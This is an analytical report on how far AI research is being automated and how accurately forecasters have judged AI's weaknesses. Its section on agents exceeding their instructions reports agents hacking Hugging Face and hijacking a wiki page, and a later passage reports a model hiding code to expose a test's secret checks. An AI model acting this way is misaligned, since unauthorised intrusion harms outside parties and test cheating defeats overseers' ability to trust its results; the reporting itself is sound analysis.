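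A lot of AI research also produces a number that a program can check. For example, a test can measure whether a change to a small model's training makes it learn faster. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations in which agents beat expert humans at tasks like this, including speeding up the training of a model about as capable as GPT-2. Mistakes also usually do little harm, because a failed experiment mostly wastes computing time. If one idea in ten works and a reliable test can recognise it, an agent that tries twenty ideas has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works. A law firm can't use this approach, because it can't file many versions of a brief to see which one the judge accepts.

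Models seem to have improved fastest on work of this kind. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI progress on four measures and found one on three. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, which developers had targeted. On the fourth, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. It showed no acceleration, although there was little early data to compare against.

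Other parts of AI research have no score to improve. Someone has to choose a question, decide what evidence would settle it, and recognise when an approach has failed. Some ideas also have to be tested on large models, because a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and these tests can tie up a large part of a company's computers.

### What the laboratories report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, says that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whether or not it does useful work. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked, so the growth is still striking. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

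OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows for human help, and over six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks, so if agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, for example, they completed fewer than 30% without help.

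People still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote. Agents were much better at fixing problems. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether its agents' tasks succeeded, and says success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks in several ranges of length. Ramez Naam interprets the data less favourably. He estimates that the length of real research tasks the agents completed 80% of the time stayed near 15 minutes throughout. OpenAI doesn't give a figure for this, so his outside estimate deserves little weight by itself.

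Both claims could be true. If success on 15-minute tasks stayed at 80% while success on four-hour tasks rose from 40% to 55%, agents would have improved even though their 80% horizon stayed at 15 minutes. Researchers may also have started giving agents harder tasks of the same length, in which case agents had to improve to keep the same success rate. But METR's 80% horizons grew severalfold between mid-2025 and spring 2026. If the horizon on OpenAI's own work really was flat, METR's tasks are a poor guide to how fast AI is taking over research.

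Anthropic's index, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, instead rates each kind of research and development work on Epoch AI's scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human involved). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

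To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and a separate copy of Claude rated it, so Anthropic was using its own product to judge how much that product does. Tadepalli (2026) adds in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that Anthropic weighted the categories by staff time but published only the totals, so outsiders can't see which tasks lag behind.

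The formula for the ceiling on output when some tasks still need people also applies to research, and the result depends heavily on which level counts as automated. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution of 0.61, automation hasn't raised the ceiling at all if only AL5 counts. The ceiling is 2.2 times the old research output if AL4 counts, and roughly 370 times if AL3 counts. The lower figures seem much closer to the truth, since people still direct or supervise all of this work.

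Checking has already become a constraint. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude was producing so much code that human review became the bottleneck. Anthropic called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share *a* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*]

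If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project goes only 1.8 times faster.

### How much faster is research going?

These figures don't measure the pace of AI progress itself. Anthropic has estimated that doubling its overall progress by making staff more productive would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. If the observed gain was fourfold, researchers would have to work about forty times faster to double the pace. Redwood Research disputes this estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It guesses that working five times faster would be enough, and it interprets a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about eight.

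If progress rises as a fixed power of the speed of research labour, these estimates also imply how much faster progress would be if that labour sped up fourfold.

| Source of the estimate | Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Progress with a fourfold labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.8 times as fast |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood understands it | 8 times | 1.6 times |
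| Anthropic | About 40 times | 1.3 times |

The disagreement is about how much research depends on labour rather than on computing power or waiting for experiments to finish. The fourfold gain is also doubtful. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, cites METR research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys of this kind. METR also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

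### Giving an agent the whole project

Kirgis and colleagues, who include several members of the Princeton team that studied agent reliability, tested whether agents could do research without a person choosing the direction. They didn't want to rely on ordinary peer review because it is erratic. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that repeating the review would reject about half of the accepted papers. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

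The researchers instead took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave them to agents and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the inputs to a model for tabular data no longer resemble its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented processors for experiments and full web access.

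The agents did practically all of the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, got crashed machines working again and produced complete papers. This surprised nine of the eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand, who had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But Kirgis and colleagues gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections.

The initial ideas were sensible and similar to the authors' own starting ideas. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and quickly gave up on the more ambitious ideas. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both then spent days refining narrow negative findings. An AI reviewer rejected every draft, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

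Hallucination did almost no damage. Subagents, the copies to which the main agent delegated work, invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time because it had instructions to double-check. Unreliability over a long task was more of a problem. The agents acknowledged rules early and later ignored them, and both papers broke the page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review. Papers of the right length would also have failed. The agents struggled most to judge what a good answer to the question would look like, which is closer to the lack of original insight on AISI's list than to hallucination or ignoring instructions.

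This matters for forecasts that expect coding agents to lead to automated research. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* says the AI 2027 scenario assumes that very strong coding agents will develop into research agents with a better understanding of experiments. The agents in this test could write the code but lacked that understanding.

The AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms as the human experts, so AI reviews may help developers fix these weaknesses. If a model can tell good research from bad, a developer can train other models on its judgments. But both papers were poor, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

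Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A rerun of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software produced similar failures, although the agent used up its budget in just over two days. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, and better models have appeared since. They also don't know how much AI development depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from raising well-defined scores, agents that are good only at engineering could speed it up a great deal.

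### When would research speed itself up?

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, asks what it would take for progress to keep accelerating even if a company hired no more researchers and bought no more computers. He calls this a software-driven intelligence explosion. His model treats research tasks as weak links, like the tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model of the economy.

Better AI helps in two ways. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. (Doing the same task better counts as efficiency, which isn't how most people use the word.)

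Making AI more efficient can't sustain an explosion in research progress by itself. If AI does half of the tasks using almost no computing power but people still have to do the rest, the human work limits how fast research can go. Making AI capable of more kinds of task isn't enough by itself either, because the company has a fixed number of computers, and spreading them across more tasks leaves fewer for each.

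Both also have to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. AI researchers have already made some of the easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Tadepalli therefore calculates a "return" for each kind of improvement, which is the number of times efficiency or the capability ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A return above 1 means that each doubling of effort produces more than enough improvement to drive the next doubling, while a return below 1 means that progress slows down. An explosion requires both returns to be above 1.

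He estimates them from

efficiency return = *e* / *g*

capability return = (*k* × *q* × *m*) / [(1 − *s*) × *g*]

| Input | Main value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *e* | 0.92 | Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year |
| *g* | 0.86 | Research staff grow about 2.4-fold a year |
| *m* | 1.93 | METR's 50% horizon doubles every 131 days |
| *q* | 0.46 | Share of horizon growth due to better software rather than more computing power |
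| *k* | 1.31 | Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work |
| *s* | 0.61 | Elasticity of substitution between tasks |

(The first three are continuous yearly growth rates, so 0.92 means growth by a factor of e^0.92.)

The estimated efficiency return is 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), and the estimated capability return is 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs at random from plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the sets, only the capability return was in 37%, only the efficiency return was in 7%, and neither was in 7%. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect the published evidence, which is noisy and mostly old.

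Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, so it is more likely to be the limit. It is also the least certain input. Of the four estimates behind the figure of 0.92, three lie between 0.92 and 1.17, and the fourth is 0.09. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than knowing the other five inputs combined.

If this is right, agents' failure on long tasks is less of an obstacle than it looks. That failure is mainly a matter of capability, and capability growth could be less than a third of its estimated rate and still be fast enough. But the estimate depends heavily on *k*, which describes how much research work lies in very long tasks. Tadepalli fitted *k* to METR's tasks above four hours, only 15 of which had human timings. Fitting it to tasks above one hour gives 0.52, which means that each doubling of the horizon automates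 only 30% of the remaining work.

### Is succeeding half the time enough?

The capability estimate also treats a task as automated once it is shorter than the 50% horizon, which is a low standard. Tadepalli defends this on the grounds that his formula uses only the horizon's growth rate, and METR's original data gave almost identical doubling times at 50% and 80% success. A stricter standard would then delay automation without changing its pace. For instance, if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, it reaches any given length about ten months later.

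The defence fails if the 50% and 99% horizons grow at different rates. On METR's curve, the 99% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 99^(1/*β*), where *β* measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model's 50% horizon is 12 hours and *β* is 0.8, which puts its 99% horizon at 2.3 minutes. A year later, at Tadepalli's growth rate, the 50% horizon would be about 83 hours, nearly seven times as long. But if *β* has also fallen to 0.6, the 99% horizon would still be 2.3 minutes.

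METR's 80% horizon is growing much too fast for the capability return to drop to 1. That would require a doubling time of about 15 months, and AISI estimates 4.2 months. Nobody has measured growth at 99%. On real research tasks, though, Naam's reading implies no growth at 80% for half a year, which would make the capability return zero. So the choice between METR's tasks and OpenAI's own work affects the capability return much more than the choice between 50% and 80%.

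The right standard also depends on whether a program can check the result. If it can, an agent that succeeds half the time needs two independent attempts on average, so its unreliability makes it less efficient by using more computing power. If only a person can check the result, a person still has to do part of the task.

Tadepalli also assumes that the share of research tasks only humans can do keeps shrinking at the same rate indefinitely. If poor judgement permanently left 5% of tasks to humans, then at his elasticity research output could rise to at most around 2,000 times its old level. If tasks can hardly replace each other, the limit would be 20 times. Even a permanent weakness could therefore allow a very large speed-up, provided the company had enough computing power.

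That is a big condition, because the model includes only the computing power that runs the automated researchers, not what they would need for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. He cites a study which found that research labour and computing power replace each other easily when all research computing is counted, but hardly at all for experiments at the scale of the largest models. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI will become better than any person at choosing what to research, which could speed up research.

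*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) looks at the whole set of feedback loops. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when the thing before it rises by 1%. The product of the elasticities around the loop determines whether successive improvements shrink or grow. Suppose that models 1% better raise research output by 0.5%, and that 1% more research output makes models 1.2% better. The product is 0.6, so an initial improvement of 1% leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and the total levels off at 2.5%. If the product were above 1, each improvement would be bigger than the one before.

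They roughly estimate that the loops aren't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but seem to be getting stronger. A single weak link can keep the product low. For example, if human reviewers are already fully occupied, more code leads to very little additional research, however good the models are at writing it. Review time is therefore useful for outside forecasters to track, although companies publish little about it.

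### Agents that exceed their instructions

Safety problems have slowed AI research more visibly than hallucination has. After agents at OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August, early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led to more restrictions. Computing power for Astra-class experiments fell by a further 59% the following week.

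OpenAI says that the computing power used for other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The restrictions therefore changed which models researchers worked on much more than how much work they did. This shift may still slow automation, because the strongest models are most likely to make good researchers.

In early September, Fortune (2026) described evidence that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident the company had not disclosed. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

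The usual measures miss this kind of unreliability. An agent may finish a long task correctly but do something unauthorised along the way, and the run would still be counted as a success when measuring its time horizon. AI research seemed easier to automate partly because failed experiments do little harm, but an agent that breaks into another company's systems can delay the work of a whole research organisation. Better monitoring might solve much of this without any improvement in the model, so the bottleneck could be short-lived.

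### Would automated research cure the other weaknesses?

Some writers, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, doubt that automated researchers would soon fix all the remaining weaknesses. They argue that a system can't get good at solving problems without access to those problems, and that for most work this access comes only through slow contact with the real world. Automated researchers could invent a better training method in an afternoon, but they still wouldn't know which of the university websites that Toner's colleague uses is out of date.

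On this view, AI could take over much of AI research while remaining mediocre at much ordinary office work. Epoch AI's findings fit this argument, since progress was uneven and accelerated where developers had automatic checks and concentrated their training. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy tasks among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting advanced AI.

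The argument is weaker for some faults than for others. A laboratory can train models on short factual questions or long programming tasks without waiting for anyone outside, but faster research can't shorten the years that a business strategy takes to succeed or fail.

However, people learn new jobs from far fewer examples than current models need, so learning can be fast even when feedback is slow. If automated researchers found a way for models to learn as efficiently as people do, a few months in an office might be enough for a model to learn a job. That would be a breakthrough in adaptability, which is on AISI's list of weaknesses, and it would require the kind of original research that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test failed at.

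## How do forecasters treat these weaknesses, and how accurate have they been?

Some forecasts of how long AI's weaknesses would last are now old enough to test. Since 2025, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve at tasks whose results a program can check. Most forecasts about jobs, however, predicted that AI would replace workers sooner than it has.

### Where the weaknesses enter a forecast

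Some forecasters quantify unreliability on long tasks. The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, tries to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group used to choose a time horizon such a system would need and then estimate when models would reach it.

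In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, cut his requirement from three years to one year, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Lowering the required horizon from three years to one probably explains less than half of Kokotajlo's change. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Counting a year as 2,000 working hours, models needed 12.3 more doublings to reach three years and 10.7 to reach one, a difference of about six months if the horizon doubles every four months. Kokotajlo had also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which cuts the time needed for 12.3 doublings from 68 months to 49. Even with both changes,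 a steady trend wouldn't reach one year until about September 2029, so his earlier date depends on growth speeding up.

By August the group had lost some confidence in this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If *u* is the present speed-up, *U* the speed-up at which the Automated Coder arrives, and *d* the time in which *u* − 1 doubles, the wait is

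*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)]

Kokotajlo sets *u* at 2, *U* at 20 and *d* at five months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. The date depends heavily on *u*. The average answer in an Anthropic staff survey was a fourfold speed-up, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would push it back to spring 2030.

This method no longer needs separate estimates for hallucination and unreliability, because the time people spend catching errors already reduces the speed-up. Brendan Halstead points out in the same AI Futures Project post that this may not be enough. If good judgement and trustworthiness are necessary alongside technical skill and improve more slowly, they could be a weak link that holds back the speed-up more in future than it has so far.

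Other forecasters define artificial general intelligence (AGI) so that a serious weakness in one occupation is enough to rule it out. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys a panel of experts, says AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that still made up too many citations to match a good lawyer would not qualify, however well it did everything else. In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expects it in 2050.

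The definition can't be the main reason for such a late date, because the AI Futures Project uses one that is about as demanding. Its "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" must be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave this a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They assumed that nobody would deliberately slow progress, and they wrote in November, with evidence that FRI's panel hadn't seen in the spring. Even so, a gap of more than twenty years suggests that the two groups disagree about how quickly the weaknesses will disappear.

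### Karpathy and Marcus

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led Tesla's self-driving work, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025 that it would take about a decade for agents to work like employees. He said they couldn't keep learning on the job and weren't good enough at using computers. He added that at Tesla, each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, took about as much work as the one before. Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

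If software agents improve at the rate METR has measured, they should gain nines of reliability faster than Tesla, which needed roughly two years for each. If the time horizon doubles every four months and the hazard rate is constant, each extra nine would take about 13 months. Three more nines would then take just over three years instead of about six, assuming that the horizon grows this fast at very high success rates.

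Within two months, Karpathy had tried newer coding agents and was writing that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The careers advice organization 80,000 Hours calls this a complete reversal. That seems too strong, because his December remarks were about programming. Someone can be astonished by coding agents and still think a general digital employee is years away.

The breakthrough weakens the argument that agents need continual learning before they can be useful. Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, saw no progress on continual learning beforehand. He thinks the chance of a mistake at each step fell until delegating a well-specified task was quicker than doing it yourself.

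Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, argues that language models hallucinate because they learn which words tend to go together but don't keep a separate, reliable record of facts about each person or thing. He described a similar fault in neural networks in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He concludes that more data and computing power won't fix the problem, and that AI needs to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

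One reply to Marcus is that developers have greatly reduced hallucination by rewarding models for declining to answer and by letting them search. He can answer that a model with a search engine or a calculator is already partly the hybrid system he recommends. This makes his view hard to score as a forecast, because it could hold even if hallucinations became very rare.

Marcus has also made a forecast that can be checked. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not manage three of these five things by 2029:

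- follow a film well enough to explain what is going on
- answer questions about a novel reliably
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a program can check.

The last prediction looks close to being proved wrong, though the cooking one looks much safer. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, a November 2026 newsletter, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a program check each step, and Anthropic later used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Writing such a proof isn't the same as translating any existing one, but it is hard to believe that models won't be able to do that before 2029.

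### Forecasts that weaknesses would last

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne named three "engineering bottlenecks" to automation: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. A group of researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained an algorithm on those labels, using nine measures of the bottlenecks, and applied it to 702 occupations. They concluded that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

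The forecast that creativity would hold back automation has been the least accurate. "The Future of Employment" gave writers and fine artists about a 4% chance of automation, but AI now produces competent text and pictures in seconds, even if the best human work is still better. The forecast about handling physical objects has held up well, since robots still rarely cost less than people. The evidence on social skills is mixed. Francesco Salvi and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4, given a few facts about its human opponent, was the more persuasive side in 64% of online debates that were not tied, but looking after a frightened patient in person is still done by people.

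They also seem to have underestimated how much physical skill some jobs need. They gave restaurant cooks a 96% chance of automation and accountants 94%, yet the United States still employs more than a million of each. However, their figures describe what might become technically possible and don't predict job losses. The two decades they cover also don't end until 2033.

Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case*, posted on LessWrong in March 2025, is easier to score. It argued that language models had learned a large stock of templates and would fail on anything far from them.

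| Prediction | What had happened by late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and later models would bring only subtle improvements | METR's 50% horizon rose from about 1 hour to at least 16 | Wrong |
| Models would remain terrible at staying on course in long, complex work | Large gains in programming, but AI managers still lose money running real shops | Wrong for programming, mostly right for running a business |
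| Reinforcement learning would help little where results are hard to check | Big gains on office tasks, but METR still found models weaker at judgement than coding | Partly right |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would probably be beaten by the end of 2025 | OpenAI reported about 40% for GPT-5.2 on its three easier tiers that December | Wrong, too optimistic |
| Reports of AI making discoveries by itself would prove misleading or cherry-picked | An OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry in May 2026 | Wrong in mathematics |
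| AI would replace few workers outright | Two of the 58 companies in Anthropic's interviews had eliminated a job completely | Right so far |
| Reaching AGI would take a different approach | Undecided | Open |

The office tasks come from GDPval, an OpenAI test covering 44 professions. According to 80,000 Hours, the best models beat human professionals on about 40% of its tasks in September 2025. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. These scores need qualifying because the later graders were AI models and GDPval's tasks are well specified.

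AI does much worse when it has to run something. The bank balance of a Stockholm café managed by an AI called Mona fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Mona arranged an electricity supplier and hired two baristas, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them. New cafés often fail under human managers too, so the mistakes are better evidence of Mona's weaknesses than the losses are.

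Ruthenis was right that METR's tasks were much tidier than real work, but wrongly inferred that progress on them was mostly an illusion. Models were getting much better at tidy tasks and improving more slowly at messy ones. Ruthenis also conceded that the post's other predictions might not hold if AI "solved" mathematics. Proofs like the one Mowshowitz reports bring AI much closer to doing that.

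In spring 2025, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum made a different case against near-term AGI. OpenAI's o3 had scored only 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and models were still "hallucinating a lot" after two years of progress. The writer expected models to be only somewhat better in another two years. A commenter suggested that scores might jump within one or two model generations, as they had on other tests.

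The commenter was right about the puzzles, since the best system passed 50% before the end of the year. Hallucination lasted longer, though it became less common. Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche*, a September 2026 comparison of models, gives OpenAI's own figures for factual error rates: 3.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 4.5% for GPT-6 Sol and 7.6% for the small GPT-6 Luna. If those are shares of individual claims, an Astra report with 50 claims would contain about two errors.

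The writer also said that a low ARC-AGI-2 score showed a model was not AGI, but a high score wouldn't show that it was. This is logically sound, because passing the test may be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. But if failing a test makes AGI seem further off, passing it must make AGI seem at least a little closer. Someone who counts only the failures will become more sceptical each time models fail a new test, even if they have since passed the old ones.

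### Forecasts that expected a quick end

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. AI soon matched or beat specialists on some narrow tasks. In 2020, for example, Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google reported a system that outperformed six radiologists at finding breast cancer in mammograms. But American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts in 2025. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

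Part of his mistake was to treat one task as the whole job, and even AI that interpreted images with complete accuracy wouldn't have made his forecast about jobs come true. A 2013 study of Vancouver hospitals found that radiologists spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that instantly, each radiologist could do 1.6 times as much work, and hospitals might use the extra capacity to order more scans.

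In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. He was early, as agents became widely useful only in December, and mainly to programmers. 80,000 Hours exaggerates in recalling that by October everyone found agents too unreliable to use for anything, since Claude Code was already bringing in revenue at a rate of $500 million a year by September.

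AI 2027 is a better test because it contains many specific predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and the group put it at 70% to 90% in August.

| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
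| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| 80% horizon at the end of 2025, as graphed | About 4 hours | 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 |

The worst forecasting error concerns the weakness most important to this report. In August 2025, GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which a commenter on tdo's LessWrong page called strong evidence against the scenario's curve. Even Claude Mythos Preview, at 3.1 hours in May 2026, hadn't reached the four hours the graph showed for December 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo say the graph contained an error, and that horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace their model actually implied. That may be true, but readers in April 2025 could see only the graph.

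However, the scenario described agents in 2025 as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. It predicted that coding agents would start to change the programming profession while personal assistants struggled to find users. This was a good description of 2025, and more accurate than Altman's.

The scenario was also faster than its authors expected. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, according to 80,000 Hours, they expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than in the story. Lifland's median was 2030. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would therefore be faster than some of its authors had predicted.

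### A reversal within weeks

In January 2026 Wiblin recorded an episode for 80,000 Hours explaining why so many people had come to expect AGI later. During 2025, the estimate for strong AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from July 2031 to November 2033. Wiblin argued that reasoning models hadn't become much better at practical tasks like booking flights. Over two-thirds of their gains seemed to come from thinking for longer, which was becoming too expensive to continue. They also still couldn't learn on the job.

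By February the organisation had added an update saying that opinion had reversed. In July, Wiblin said that the January episode was perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published, and that his own expected date was now about a year earlier. In January he would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027, but by July he could imagine it.

He had good reason to change his mind about cost, because a Redwood Research analysis found that running AI on METR's tasks still cost only about 3% as much as paying a person, even as the tasks got longer. But he had seen no breakthrough in continual learning, and he listed AI's poor performance on messy work as a reason to expect AGI later. He had moved his date earlier even though these two weaknesses, which had worried people in 2025, remained.

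In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research cut his estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. By the following spring, he expected faster progress again. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that the newer trend in 80% horizons brought month-long tasks forward by only about six months, while Greenblatt had brought his median forward by two years. Greenblatt replied that he now expected more acceleration from AI itself and an earlier speed-up in the horizon trend. Most of the change in his forecast therefore came from what he expected to follow from the measurements.

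Measured AI progress has been steadier than forecasters' views of it. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen at roughly the same rate since late 2024, while forecasters grew pessimistic in autumn 2025 and then excited afterwards. Wiblin says METR's time horizons also grew about as he had expected. Anyone who extended either trend would have avoided both swings in opinion, but might still have missed the moment when agents became worth using.

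### Which way the errors lean

On tasks a program can check, recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In spring 2026, the median expert on FRI's panel predicted that the best 80% horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. METR's tracker showed 3.1 hours on 8 May. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would have passed 3.4 hours by the end of May and would reach about 12 hours by the end of December.

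The 3.1 hours is still the last clear public value for the tasks METR used then. In June METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, but found more cheating than in any other public model tested with the same software. For example, the model hid code in its submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. The model's time horizon depends heavily on how one counts such attempts. The longer tasks METR added in November also make newer figures harder to compare with the panel's forecast.

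Forecasters who follow AI closely have also underestimated the pace of progress recently. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises a study of Anthropic's internal data that METR published on 5 November. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

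The AI Futures Project's August model gave an AI-driven acceleration this large less than a 4% chance, even under Kokotajlo's aggressive assumptions. Lifland and colleagues now all expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected research to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times faster this year, and that METR's own team was surprised.

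All of these misses depend on one study, so they aren't independent. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR also warns that the index behind the estimate measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Naam argues that forecasters have been too optimistic about real work, even if they have been too pessimistic about tests. He finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

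The errors in earlier forecasts of capability were less one-sided. In a survey at the start of 2025, forecasters who were mostly enthusiastic about AI expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of that year, and it reached 81%. Their forecasts for other benchmarks were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but about right on average.

Forecasts of job automation have tended to expect too much too soon. Hinton's and Altman's predictions were both early, and Ruthenis, who was wrong about much else, correctly predicted that AI would replace few workers by now. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people remember famous predictions of mass replacement better than cautious ones. Frey and Osborne's deadline also hasn't passed, and employers may take years to act on abilities that models gained in 2026.

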